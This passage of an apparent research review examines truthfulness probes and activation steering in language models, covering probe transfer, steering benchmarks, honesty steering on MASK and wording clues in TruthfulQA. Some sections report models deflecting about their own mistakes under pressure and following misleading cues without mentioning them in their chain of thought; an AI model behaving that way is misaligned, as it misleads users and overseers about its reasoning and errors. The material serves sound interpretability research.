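so the probes appear to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and that the two dimensions vary independently. The weighted version is

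$$\frac{100 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 3 \times (-3)}{100 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9} = \frac{99.91}{100.09} \approx 0.998$$

In practice the two probes are almost interchangeable, because the dimension on which they disagree hardly varies.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. According to Ying and colleagues, Azizian and colleagues had used the ordinary cosine and found only a moderate correlation of 0.59 with transfer. Some of the directions that Azizian and colleagues called orthogonal may therefore have been similar in the dimensions that matter for transfer, which weakens the use of orthogonality as evidence against a general truth direction.

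The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the formula is mathematically the same as the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. If a probe from another dataset scores the examples much as the test dataset's own probe does, it will classify them about as well. The formula explains why some probes transfer better than others, but using it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test dataset, and anyone who has those labels can measure the transfer directly. Ying and colleagues validated the formula for detection and didn't use it to predict how well steering would transfer.

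### Steering on SimpleQA Verified

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions influence answers to obscure factual questions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified, which is a proper target benchmark because they did not fit any direction on it.

For each question $q$, they paired the correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ taken from another question of the same kind, so that a person's name competed with another person's name. They measured the gap between the two log-probabilities:

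$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

An intervention helps if it widens the gap. The researchers steered the model by adding a truth direction, with a strength of −2, to a constant in its 15th layer. The strength is apparently negative because they label lies as the positive class, so subtracting the direction should move the model towards truth.

Researchers compared one general truth direction with 14 domain-specific ones. To find the domain-specific directions, they trained a probe on all domains at once, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until little shared information remained. They then trained a separate probe on each domain. The domains included the five truth types, sycophantic lying and several older collections of simple factual statements.

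The domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the model originally gave the right answer twice the probability of the wrong one, the first change would raise that ratio to about 2.10 and the second would lower it to about 1.86.

Steering mostly strengthened or weakened preferences that the model already had. Its effect was smallest, close to zero, in the tenth of questions where the model most favoured the wrong answer and help would have been most useful. In the tenth where the model was already most confident of the right answer, the domain-specific directions widened the gap by about 0.10 and the general direction narrowed it by about 0.11.

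The domain-specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely and left the right answer's probability about the same. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong answer's more. Ying and colleagues suspect that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with SimpleQA. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which is consistent with that explanation. A direction shared only by factual domains might do better than one that also covers sycophancy and deception.

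The test covers a single 8B model, and it measures shifts in confidence rather than corrected answers. It is also much easier than answering the questions, because the model only has to recognise that a name from an unrelated question doesn't fit, not produce the right name. The model initially preferred the wrong answer in only about a tenth of the pairs, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments Llama-3.1-8B answered 5.4% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. Ying and colleagues also report no results for a random direction, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary push would produce similarly small changes.

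### Why a good detector can steer badly

The general direction detected falsehood in every domain but made the model slightly worse at answering factual questions. Two other 2026 papers help explain how this can happen.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions along a continuous path. At one end is a direction tuned to separate true from false as cleanly as possible. At the other is the plain difference between the two averages, which ITI uses. The formula for the path is

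$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection. As λ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$.

Another invented example with two dimensions shows why small and large values of λ give different directions. Suppose true answers exceed false ones by an average of 3 units in the first dimension and 1 unit in the second, and the variance within each class is 9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With λ = 0, the weights are 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 1/0.1 = 10. The detector relies on the second dimension thirty times as heavily as the first because the second's lower variance makes it a more reliable sign. But most of the difference between true and false answers lies in the first dimension,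 which steering along the detector's direction would change very little. With λ = 100, the weights become about 0.028 and 0.010, close to the 3-to-1 ratio of the plain difference.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap between the true answer and the best false one.

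The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference between averages. The order was reversed for steering on TruthfulQA, where the best detector moved the answers only 21 to 64% as far as the plain difference did. No other direction on the path clearly beat the plain difference. Steering worked better with directions nearer the plain difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. Li and colleagues had found the same ordering when they steered LLaMA-7B.

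This matters for the SimpleQA Verified result because Ying and colleagues steered with directions taken from probes, and directions built from differences between averages might have had larger effects. It also means that probe transfer results, however good, can't be used to predict steering transfer. Sadeghi and Becker fitted and tested their truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA, so their results show the gap between detecting and steering on the source benchmark, but not how it changes on a target benchmark.

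They also tested transfer between models by learning a mapping from one model's activations to another's. Detectors kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. The plain difference kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect, and it kept less than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. Most of these comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, but a direction's ability to detect truth again seems to transfer more easily than its ability to steer.

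Adding a direction can even reduce the trait it detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) studied truthfulness and four other traits, such as wealth-seeking, by steering individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For some heads, the direction pointed towards examples that showed the trait and separated them very well from those that didn't, yet adding it made the model show less of the trait. One head in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding its direction steadily made wealth-seeking answers less likely.

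To find inverted heads without generating text, Torop and colleagues steered one head at a time and watched later heads that also detected the trait. They classified the steered head's direction as inverted if the later heads responded as though the trait had become weaker. This rule classified 81% of 90 test directions correctly. They then reran ITI with the signs of the inverted heads flipped, which improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments. All three exceptions were on Qwen.

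Correcting the signs in ITI had a large effect on Gemma's TruthfulQA results. Gemma's truthfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 both without steering and with ordinary ITI, and 0.82 with corrected signs. When Torop and colleagues tried to make Gemma less truthful with ordinary ITI, its score rose to 0.75.

Because ITI chooses heads by detection alone, it can easily combine heads that push in opposite directions. Torop and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains some of the variation in ITI's results between models. It may also be one reason ITI improved the newer models that Skifstad and colleagues tested so little. The mismatch also makes a failed transfer test harder to interpret, because the two benchmarks may share a usable direction that the intervention applied with the wrong sign in some heads. The truthfulness experiments used only TruthfulQA, so they don't show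 whether the same heads need flipping for another question set.

### Whether the source or the target matters more

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the origin of a steering vector hardly mattered, although the discussion so far assumes that it does. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* examines whether models mention what influenced their answers in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option. Models often follow such a cue without mentioning it. The researchers built steering vectors from the difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't, then measured how much steering increased the share of responses that mentioned it.

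The experiments used three question sets: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). For Gemma-3 12B, steering with a vector from the same set raised the rate of mentioning the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Vectors from the other sets did about as well on each target. Nearly any vector worked on MMLU, and none had much effect on GPQA. Across settings, a transferred vector's effect correlated with how well the target responded to its own vector, not with how well the source had responded.

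The oddest result came from Qwen-3.5 9B, where vectors learned from MMLU and BBH had no useful effect on those sets but did work on GPQA. How the vector was built also mattered little. On MMLU, four methods, including one whose training text named no specific cue, gave Gemma-3 12B gains of 24 to 28 points. Across the four cues tried on GPQA, how well a probe could detect that a model had mentioned the cue did not predict how well steering worked.

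These results have limits. Steering had almost no effect on the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, so there was no effect to transfer. Each setting had only 129 to 165 test questions, too few to detect small differences between source vectors. The vectors may also transfer easily because mentioning a cue is a simple writing habit that varies little with the question's topic.

If factual questions worked the same way, a failed transfer from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA might be due more to TriviaQA than to the TruthfulQA vector, and looking for a better source would be wasted effort. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. They measured whether the reasoning mentioned a cue and checked accuracy only as a side effect, finding that it rose in some cases and fell in others. A proper test would be to learn vectors from several factual question sets and try each vector on all of them. The steering studies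 by Li, Zhang, Cheng and their colleagues can't replace this test, because they used directions learned only from TruthfulQA.

Those studies hint that the target matters. In all five of their comparisons that include both sets, steering improved scores more on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. But the models started with higher scores on TriviaQA each time, which left less room to improve. The SimpleQA Verified experiment suggests that the source of the direction matters. With the target held fixed, most domain-specific directions improved the model's preferences, but the one learned from sycophancy made them worse.

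## Wrong answers with different causes

Steering may help more on one target benchmark than on another because the model gets their questions wrong for different reasons. A false answer can have at least four causes:

- The model repeats a popular misconception although its activations also encode the truth, as may happen with knuckle cracking and arthritis.
- The model never learned the fact, such as an Algerian painter's date of birth, and produces a plausible guess.
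- The prompt includes a document, and the model ignores or misuses it.
- The model states something it doesn't believe, for example because the prompt tells it to deny a mistake.

Pushing a model towards information it already stores can help only with the misconception and perhaps the denial. It may make answers worse when the prompt contains a document that the model should follow instead.

### Which errors each benchmark contains

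Two earlier findings suggest that misconceptions cause many of the errors on TruthfulQA. Larger models did worse on it but better on matched trivia, and probes of LLaMA-7B's activations could often distinguish true answers from false ones. Neither finding shows how many errors misconceptions cause. A small model will also miss some questions about law or finance because it hasn't learned the answers, and clues in the wording may have helped the probes.

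On SimpleQA, small open models seem to fail mostly because they lack the facts. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning brought out stored answers on other question sets but not on SimpleQA. TriviaQA and Natural Questions fall in between. The same training removed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on Natural Questions but added little new knowledge. Many of those errors must therefore have concerned facts the model had stored but rarely stated.

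The mix of causes also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro answers most of SimpleQA Verified correctly, so it lacks far fewer of these facts than an 8B model. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) compares models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and finds that they know different facts. Two models also make mistakes on different facts among those they both know. Researchers therefore have to sort the questions again for each model.

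### Sorting questions by what a model knows

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, argue that a test of steering should include only questions whose answers the model knows, because a steering vector adds no facts. They point out that earlier steering studies, including those behind ITI, Truth Forest and TruthX, mixed known and unknown facts. Their method, WACK (short for "wrong answer despite correct knowledge"), builds a separate test for each model. For TriviaQA, it has four steps:

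1. Sample five answers to each question. If none is correct, the model doesn't know the fact. One to three correct answers mean that it is unsure, and four or five mean that it knows. Keep only the known facts.
2. Ask each remaining question after three correct example answers, then again after three wrong ones, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H.
3. Compare how highly the model ranks the correct answer in the two cases. If the rank stays the same, label the question "grounded". If the wrong examples lower the rank, and the model answered correctly after the good examples, label it a "hallucination". Discard the rest.
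4. Draw 1,000 questions with each label. Use 70% to learn the steering direction, 10% to choose settings and 20% to test.

Of 16,310 TriviaQA questions, 6,004 (37%) received a label for Llama-2-7B, and 1,451 of those were hallucinations. For Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, only 4,125 (25%) received a label. These counts are lower limits on how many of the facts each model had learned, because the last sorting step also discards some learned facts.

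Simhi and colleagues ran a parallel test on DisentQA, where each question comes with a document that contradicts the model's stored answer, and the model is supposed to follow the document. The table shows how steering different parts of Llama-2-7B affected results on both tests. For TriviaQA, "Ranked" is the percentage of questions on which the wanted answer kept its rank despite the wrong examples. For DisentQA, it is the percentage on which the wanted answer ranked at least as high as the stored one. "Written" is the percentage on which the model wrote the wanted answer.

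| Part steered | TriviaQA, ranked | TriviaQA, written | DisentQA, ranked | DisentQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Attention output of whole layers | 56.3 | 57.0 | 65.3 | 23.0 |
| Selected attention heads | 50.8 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 11.2 |
| Feed-forward modules | 49.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 | 12.4 |
| Residual stream, when flagged | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 13.9 |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The method in the last row, which steers only where a detector predicts an error, gave the largest gain on TriviaQA, nearly 13 points. About half of the answers were wrong before steering, so this is a net correction of about a quarter of the errors. On Goat-7B, the same method raised written accuracy from 48.3% to 71.9%, a net correction of nearly half of the errors. Steering selected heads, as ITI does, barely improved accuracy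 on TriviaQA, even though the direction came from TriviaQA itself.

Steering the residual stream on every question severely degraded the model's writing. On DisentQA, the steered Llama-2-7B ranked the wanted answer above the stored one 81% of the time but wrote it only 0.5% of the time, often producing only "The The The". This is the most extreme case of ranking improving without better written answers. The transfer tests for ITI and its successors scored only ranking on the target benchmarks, so they could not detect this kind of failure.

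The hallucinations in the TriviaQA test are rather artificial. A model that answers a question correctly at least four times out of five will rarely get it wrong under ordinary conditions, so Simhi and colleagues had to provoke the errors, partly by changing the label in the prompt from "answer" to "wrong answer". When Llama-2-7B then replied that green lies between red and yellow in the spectrum, it was continuing the pattern in the prompt. That is closer to playing a role than to holding a misconception, so steering that corrects such errors may not correct misconceptions.

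They also tested steering on a sample weighted to match the natural mix of TriviaQA questions, including those without a label. The effects followed a similar pattern but were weaker, as one would expect if steering can't help with unknown facts.

Later work has mostly tried to separate the causes of wrong answers more precisely. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* reports that simple classifiers that use a model's activations are moderately good at separating errors of ignorance, errors despite knowledge and correct answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) considers only wrong answers given with high certainty, and finds that they occur even when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. Such errors are a problem for interventions that treat confidence as a sign of truth, such as the confidence-based version of factuality tuning. *Do Large Language Models Know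 What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instead builds separate question sets for different causes, including gaps in knowledge, outdated knowledge and values missing from a supplied document. It is hard to find results that separate errors by cause for an intervention fitted on one benchmark and tested on another.

### How much steering could gain

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets 100 of them wrong. In 70 of the errors, the model lacks the fact, and in the other 30 it knows the fact but doesn't state it. Perfect steering would correct all 30 and spoil nothing, raising accuracy from 50% to 65%. With the proportions reversed, it would correct 70 errors and raise accuracy to 85%. The largest possible gain is therefore

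$$\Delta_{\max} = e \times k$$

where $e$ is the share of questions the model gets wrong and $k$ is the share of those errors that concern known facts. Here it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 points for one benchmark and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 points for the other.

Real steering corrects only a fraction $f$ of the known-fact errors and spoils a fraction $b$ of the answers that were right:

$$\Delta = e\,k\,f - (1 - e)\,b$$

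Suppose $f$ is 0.25, similar to the net rate for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, and $b$ is 0.05, an invented value. On average, steering then corrects 7.5 errors on the first benchmark and spoils 5 good answers, for a gain of 1.25 points. On the reversed benchmark, it corrects 17.5 errors and spoils 5 good answers, for a gain of 6.25 points. If the reversed benchmark were the source and the first the target, four fifths of the gain would appear to vanish, even though the intervention works equally well on known facts in both.

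Something like this may explain part of the gap between TruthX's gains on TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, but estimating how much requires knowing $k$ for each set.

The limit applies to written answers, though lucky guesses can push accuracy slightly past it. A model can improve on a ranking test without fully knowing the answer, as in the SimpleQA Verified steering test, where it only had to prefer the right name to an unrelated one.

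A bigger problem is deciding what counts as known. If a model gives the correct answer in 10% of its attempts, five samples will all miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and four or five of them will contain it less than once in a thousand times. WACK would therefore almost never classify the fact as known. Yet Yang and colleagues found that answers about this rare often became the model's first choice after reinforcement learning. Simhi and colleagues thought an intervention was unlikely to help when a model is unsure, and suggested that the model should decline to answer instead. That may be right for a fixed steering vector, but training can evidently recover some of these facts, so a limit calculated with WACK's strict threshold could be far too low for training.

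### When the prompt supplies a text

A model that reads a document can answer from the document or from its own memory. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to rely more on the document. They used NQSwap, a version of Natural Questions with altered passages. One question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The real answer is Arkansas, but the altered passage names Duke. A distractor passage, which is about the right subject but doesn't answer the question, says that Kentucky won in 1996.

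Goyal and Daumé learned each direction from 256 training examples. They included questions without a passage, paired with the original answer, so that steering would not damage the model's recall. They tested 500 questions under each condition. The wanted answer was Duke with the altered passage and Arkansas in the other two conditions. The table shows the percentage of wanted answers before and after steering with the difference between average activations, as in ITI.

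| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Distractor passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The other four steering methods gave similar results. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, scores rose by 8 to 27 points with the altered passage and fell by 10 to 25 points with the distractor. Without a passage, the changes ranged from −7 to +5 points, and only two of the drops appear to be statistically significant.

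The questions without a passage amount to closed-book question answering. Steering made the models much more likely to use a passage but barely changed their recall, even though the questions came from the same collection. Goyal and Daumé were trying to keep recall steady, so this isn't a failed attempt to improve it. But it shows that greatly reducing one cause of error can leave another unchanged, even when the questions share the same topics and style.

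Higher scores on altered passages can mean that a model has become less truthful by TruthfulQA's standard of literal truth about the world. Duke didn't win in 1994, so a steered model that says it did is following the passage but giving a false answer. Similarly, one DisentQA passage says that human cells have 2 chromosomes, and Simhi and colleagues count the model's stored answer of 46 as a hallucination. An intervention that moves models towards facts they have stored could therefore lower scores on both datasets while working as intended.

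Some evidence suggests that the two types of error also look different inside the model. Simhi and colleagues trained detectors to predict Llama-2-7B's errors from its activations just before it answered. Detectors trained on TriviaQA did poorly on DisentQA, and vice versa. Within the same dataset, detectors trained on either Llama-2-7B or Goat-7B did better than chance on the other model.

### Stating what the model does not believe

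MASK (Ren et al., 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) tested whether steering could prevent this. They learned an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a user asked about a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Each scenario had two versions, one instructing the model to report the mistake truthfully and the other instructing it to deflect.

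They applied the direction in three ways. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two change only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves these to a fixed point on the honest side. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects them across the boundary, so the most dishonest ones move furthest.

The table shows the percentage of honest answers on MASK and the accuracy on MMLU for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the same steering settings on both.

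| Steering | MASK, honest | MMLU, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| StMP | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Uniform | 77.1 | about 69 |
| StTP | 81.2 | 65.8 |

MASK is a proper target benchmark here because Herbster and colleagues chose the direction and settings on their own scenarios. Honesty learned in one setting transferred to another, and MASK scores also rose on Qwen3.6-27B. Steering does not always work this well. Herbster and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic in which steering cut dishonesty by only 15%, compared with about 60% for StTP. They attribute much of the difference to StTP's better training scenarios and layer choice.

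But MASK doesn't measure whether a model's beliefs are true. Suppose a model believes that Mohammed Racim was born in 1898, and a prompt pressures it to say 1910. If it says 1898, MASK counts the answer as honest, although he was born in 1896. If steering changes the answer from 1910 to 1898, the honesty score rises but factual accuracy stays the same. An ordinary trivia question doesn't pressure the model to give a different answer, so it would say 1898 with or without steering.

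MMLU is the only test of factual knowledge in the table, and all three methods lowered the score. StTP, the most effective method on MASK, lowered it by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues trace that loss to the boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions often fell on the dishonest side, so StTP altered them although there was no lie to correct.

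## Clues in the wording of benchmark answers

A gain on TruthfulQA can also fail to carry over because the method has learned the wording of the benchmark's true answers. Many questions ask what happens if you do something harmless, so true answers often begin with "Nothing" or "No", while false ones rarely do. A method that makes such answers more likely will raise the score without making the model better at telling true from false.

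In the knuckle question, the same invented probabilities are 0.020 for "Nothing in particular happens" and 0.035 for "You may develop arthritis". An intervention that doubled the probability of every answer opening with a negative word would raise the true answer to 0.040, above arthritis. The question would then count as correct on MC1, and MC2 would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. The same intervention would have no effect on the question about Mohammed Racim's date of birth, because neither the right date nor a wrong one opens with a negative word. On a benchmark whose false answers began with "No", it would lower the score. DoLa's original scoring produced much of its TruthfulQA gain in a similar way, by favouring long answers.

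### Picking the answer without the question

Turner and Kurzeja (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA without using the question. They examined 256 questions from the version with a single true answer, on which random guessing scores 22.4%.

The tree relies on two test-taking tricks, and both work on a question that asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. The options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use and the loss of innocence in children. Weed and marijuana are the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. Three of the options concern drugs, which leaves the loss of innocence, the right answer. This trick often works because the false options tend to be versions of one misconception.

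For each question, the tree uses whichever trick leaves fewer options and guesses among them. The 79.6% is an estimate based on labelling the questions by hand, and Turner and Kurzeja say it may be slightly too high. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks, still without giving it the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

Both tricks require comparing the options. Li and colleagues, and most researchers who followed them, scored each answer separately, so the model had no list of options to compare. The flaw therefore matters less for their results than for tests that print all the options in the prompt, a format that has become common.

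Lin and colleagues replied in 2025 with a version of TruthfulQA that gives two options per question, one true and one false. They chose the false answer by hand to state the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in length and format. Models' scores on the new version correlated closely with their scores on the old one, and nearly all did better with two options. Lin and colleagues reasoned that if the extra options had been helping models guess the answer, capable models should have done better on the old version. They concluded that past results were probably valid but recommended the new version.

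The close tracking is reasonable evidence, but the higher scores are weaker because guessing alone scores 50% with two options. The reply also concerns models that were not fitted to TruthfulQA, whereas an intervention learned from hundreds of the benchmark's labelled answers has much more opportunity to pick up clues in their wording.

### Six features of the answer

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked whether the two-option version still gives answers away. For each answer in its 790 pairs, they computed six features:

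- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negative words it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of those words
- how little it repeats words

They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to label answers true or false. It correctly labelled 68.9% of answers to questions left out of its training data, against 50% for guessing, without using the questions themselves or any knowledge of the world.

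Namjoo and colleagues prefer to measure such leaks by AUC (called AUROC in the probing studies). Here it is the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one. Suppose three true answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Always choosing the more common label can raise a classifier's accuracy but not its AUC. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz in which most options are false, the six features reach 75% accuracy, about what calling every answer false would achieve, and an AUC of only 0.542.

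For TruthfulQA, the AUC is 0.715, and most of its margin above chance (0.5) comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592.

A language model can do better than the six features, which reached 68.9% using only clues in the wording. Namjoo and colleagues cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), in which a small model trained on the options alone reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA. That score reflects knowledge as well as clues, because a model can recognise that "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false without seeing the question.

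Some other benchmarks have stronger clues in their wording. HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, has an AUC of 0.973. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so length is nearly enough to tell them apart. Without the length-related features, the AUC drops to 0.544. MedHallu, a similar medical benchmark, has an AUC of 0.821. The clues are much weaker in FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, where the AUC is 0.578.

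The HaluEval result also raises a question about the transfer tests for steering. A language model wrote HaluEval's false answers, just as GPT-4 wrote the false options for Natural Questions and TriviaQA in the tests of ITI. Namjoo and colleagues did not audit those options. If GPT-4's options were wordier than the reference answers, an intervention could have raised scores on the target benchmark by favouring brief replies, and the gain would look like transfer.

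### Removing the most revealing pairs

To reduce the leak, Namjoo and colleagues remove the pairs that contribute most to it, using a procedure they call Audit-Prune. It gives each pair $i$ a score:

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbb{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the gap between the pair's true and false answers on feature $f$, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average gap over all pairs, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap and 0 otherwise.

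In an invented example, a pair's true answer has 2 standard deviations more negation than its false answer, and the weight on negation is 0.6, so negation adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the score. Length adds nothing because the true answer is shorter than the false one, while true answers in the benchmark are longer on average.

Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recomputes all the scores and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit. On TruthfulQA, it removed 403 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476. This set, TruthfulQA-476, has an AUC of 0.528, and the six-feature classifier is 52.2% accurate on it. Refitting after each removal matters, because removing pairs in a fixed order never got the AUC below 0.583.

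The low AUC is partly guaranteed by the procedure, which stops only when these six features are no longer predictive. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with richer features might still find clues.

Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept 14 of the 16 questions about misquotations and 78 of the 100 in the general misconceptions category, but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions. True answers about superstitions contain a lot of negation, because acts such as breaking a mirror have no special consequences.

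### A test with the clues reversed

Namjoo and colleagues then built two new sets of 131 questions, each with a true and a false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text, a second language model checked it, and the researchers verified every pair against sources.

One set covers misconceptions but reverses the clues. Its true answers are short, positive statements, while its false ones are longer and hedged, and open with a negation. In an example from Claude's instructions, the true answer is that cracking knuckles makes harmless gas bubbles, and the false one is "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints." The other set contains neutral factual questions that begin with words such as "who" or "when". Claude's instructions for these were to write naturally and ignore features such as negation and length.

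The researchers trained classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, using the internal representations of nine language and text-embedding models, and tested them on both sets. These classifiers are essentially probes, so this tests whether truth detection transfers from TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each classifier scored the true answer above the false one. "Full" classifiers were trained on all 790 pairs, and "pruned" classifiers on TruthfulQA-476.

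| Classifier built on | Reversed clues, full | Reversed clues, pruned | Neutral, full | Neutral, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
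| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| The six features only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 67.9 |

After training on the full benchmark, five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% on the reversed set. With 131 pairs, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so only Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-large were clearly worse than guessing. The Llama classifier picked the false answer in almost three-quarters of the pairs, which is hard to explain unless it had learned the wording clues. The zeros in the last row are expected because the researchers designed the reversed set to defeat those six features.

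Training on the pruned set raised eight of the nine scores, and five of those gains were statistically significant. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs brought no such improvement and left the Llama classifier at 24.2% on average, so the benefit comes from which pairs Audit-Prune removed. Some of the reversed false answers are contorted double negatives, which may cause classification errors. But each classifier was tested on the same sentences before and after pruning, so awkward wording can't explain the improvement by itself. After pruning, the Llama classifier scored 45.0%, still no better than guessing. Pruning apparently removed a misleading clue but didn't supply a usable truth signal.

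Pruning made little difference on the neutral questions. The average over the nine classifiers went from 62.9% to 60.6%, and none of the individual changes was significant. The six features alone scored 59.5% on the same questions, and 67.9% after pruning, higher than any of the nine. The neutral answers evidently contain wording clues of their own, even though Claude had instructions to ignore such clues. It is therefore unclear how much of the classifiers' roughly 60% reflects truth, and whether it shows real transfer from misconceptions to ordinary facts, especially as Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe barely transferred.

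### When "no" is the right answer

The obvious defence of TruthfulQA's negations is that its questions concern things people wrongly believe, so the correct answer will often be "no" or "nothing happens". Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not leak so much information.

The defence works for TruthfulQA as a test of whether models repeat misconceptions, but it doesn't show that gains will transfer to other benchmarks. A method that makes a model more inclined to say "no" would make it more truthful about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck or cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, both in written answers and in multiple choice. But the same model might do worse when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, because that popular belief is true.

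Another defence is that pruning hardly changes which models rank highest. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on the full benchmark and on TruthfulQA-476. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. Pruning therefore changes the ranking somewhat more than a typical random cut, but not unusually so.

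This suggests that the clues don't greatly distort comparisons between existing models. But the ranking has the same limit as the reply by Lin and colleagues, because it compares different models rather than one model before and after an intervention. If part of the gain from ITI or TruthX came from negation, the ranking of these 14 models would not show it.

### Whether steering vectors learn the clues

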